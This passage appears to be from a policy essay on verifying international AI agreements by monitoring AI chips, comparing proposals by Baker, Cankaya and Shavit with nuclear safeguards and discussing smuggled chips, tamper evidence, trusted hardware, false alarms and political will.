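The comparison is useful because it replaces a general impression that the task is impossible with separate problems of known difficulty. But Baker counts a problem as manageable if *some* nuclear system overcame one at least as difficult, and an AI agreement might face all the problems at once. The conclusion also depends on preparations that Baker calls "tall orders", including the hardest part of the project, which is developing secure, affordable and privacy-preserving ways to check the hardware.

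Baker also reports that the strongest nuclear safeguards have had no known major failures. But few states have tested them. Earlier safeguards, designed mainly for declared facilities, missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

### Objections to monitoring AI chips

A model's weights, training data and customers' requests may be worth more to a rival than anything a camera could see in a fuel store. Cankaya proposes keeping the data on site and releasing only hashes and agreed results. This reduces the risk of leaks but does not remove it, because the isolated computers still have to process the secrets, and even a deliberate fault could leak a little information. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The proposed solution is for each government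 to rely on its own computer and let the other check its output. Both then need to trust only simple parts, such as glass splitters that they can examine under a microscope.

Chips outside the register are a more basic problem. A cluster of 450,000 smuggled chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about six hours. Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones become faster. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining an audited register with remote location checks. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. These constraints and checks work best against the largest training runs, and Shavit acknowledges that unmonitored chips set a lower limit on the size of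 run that inspectors could reliably detect.

Tamper evidence is immature even for nuclear seals, many of which independent testers have defeated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Brundage and colleagues, who call the highest level of assurance for AI "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware tamper-evident against a highly capable state, and therefore relies on guards, cameras and random inspection as well as seals. A state that wants to cheat in secret would have to get past every layer each time, because a single detection would expose it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* similarly proposes combining the chips' own security features with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify. This layered approach is reasonable for a few dozen very large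 sites but would be expensive for thousands of small ones.

More layers also produce more false alarms. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of computations a day. With a million re-runs a day and a one in 100,000 chance of an innocent mismatch in each, inspectors would have about ten cases to investigate daily. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every mismatch as cheating, but a cheater could escape detection if they routinely dismissed mismatches as faults. Cankaya wants both governments to agree in advance on how to investigate, but doesn't specify a procedure.

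This monitoring will happen only if governments want it. Baker acknowledged in 2023 that states would probably not accept verification as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority. But priorities can change quickly. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 led states to strengthen safeguards greatly, and they could move faster where the Agency already had legal powers it had not been using. An early, limited system for AI could put such powers in place before a crisis.

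The Chip Security Act would be a modest start at most, because it applies only to exported chips. Other governments would learn nothing about the chips that American companies use at home. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar complaint that inspections would put countries without nuclear weapons at a commercial disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states eased this concern by volunteering to accept safeguards on their own civil plants.
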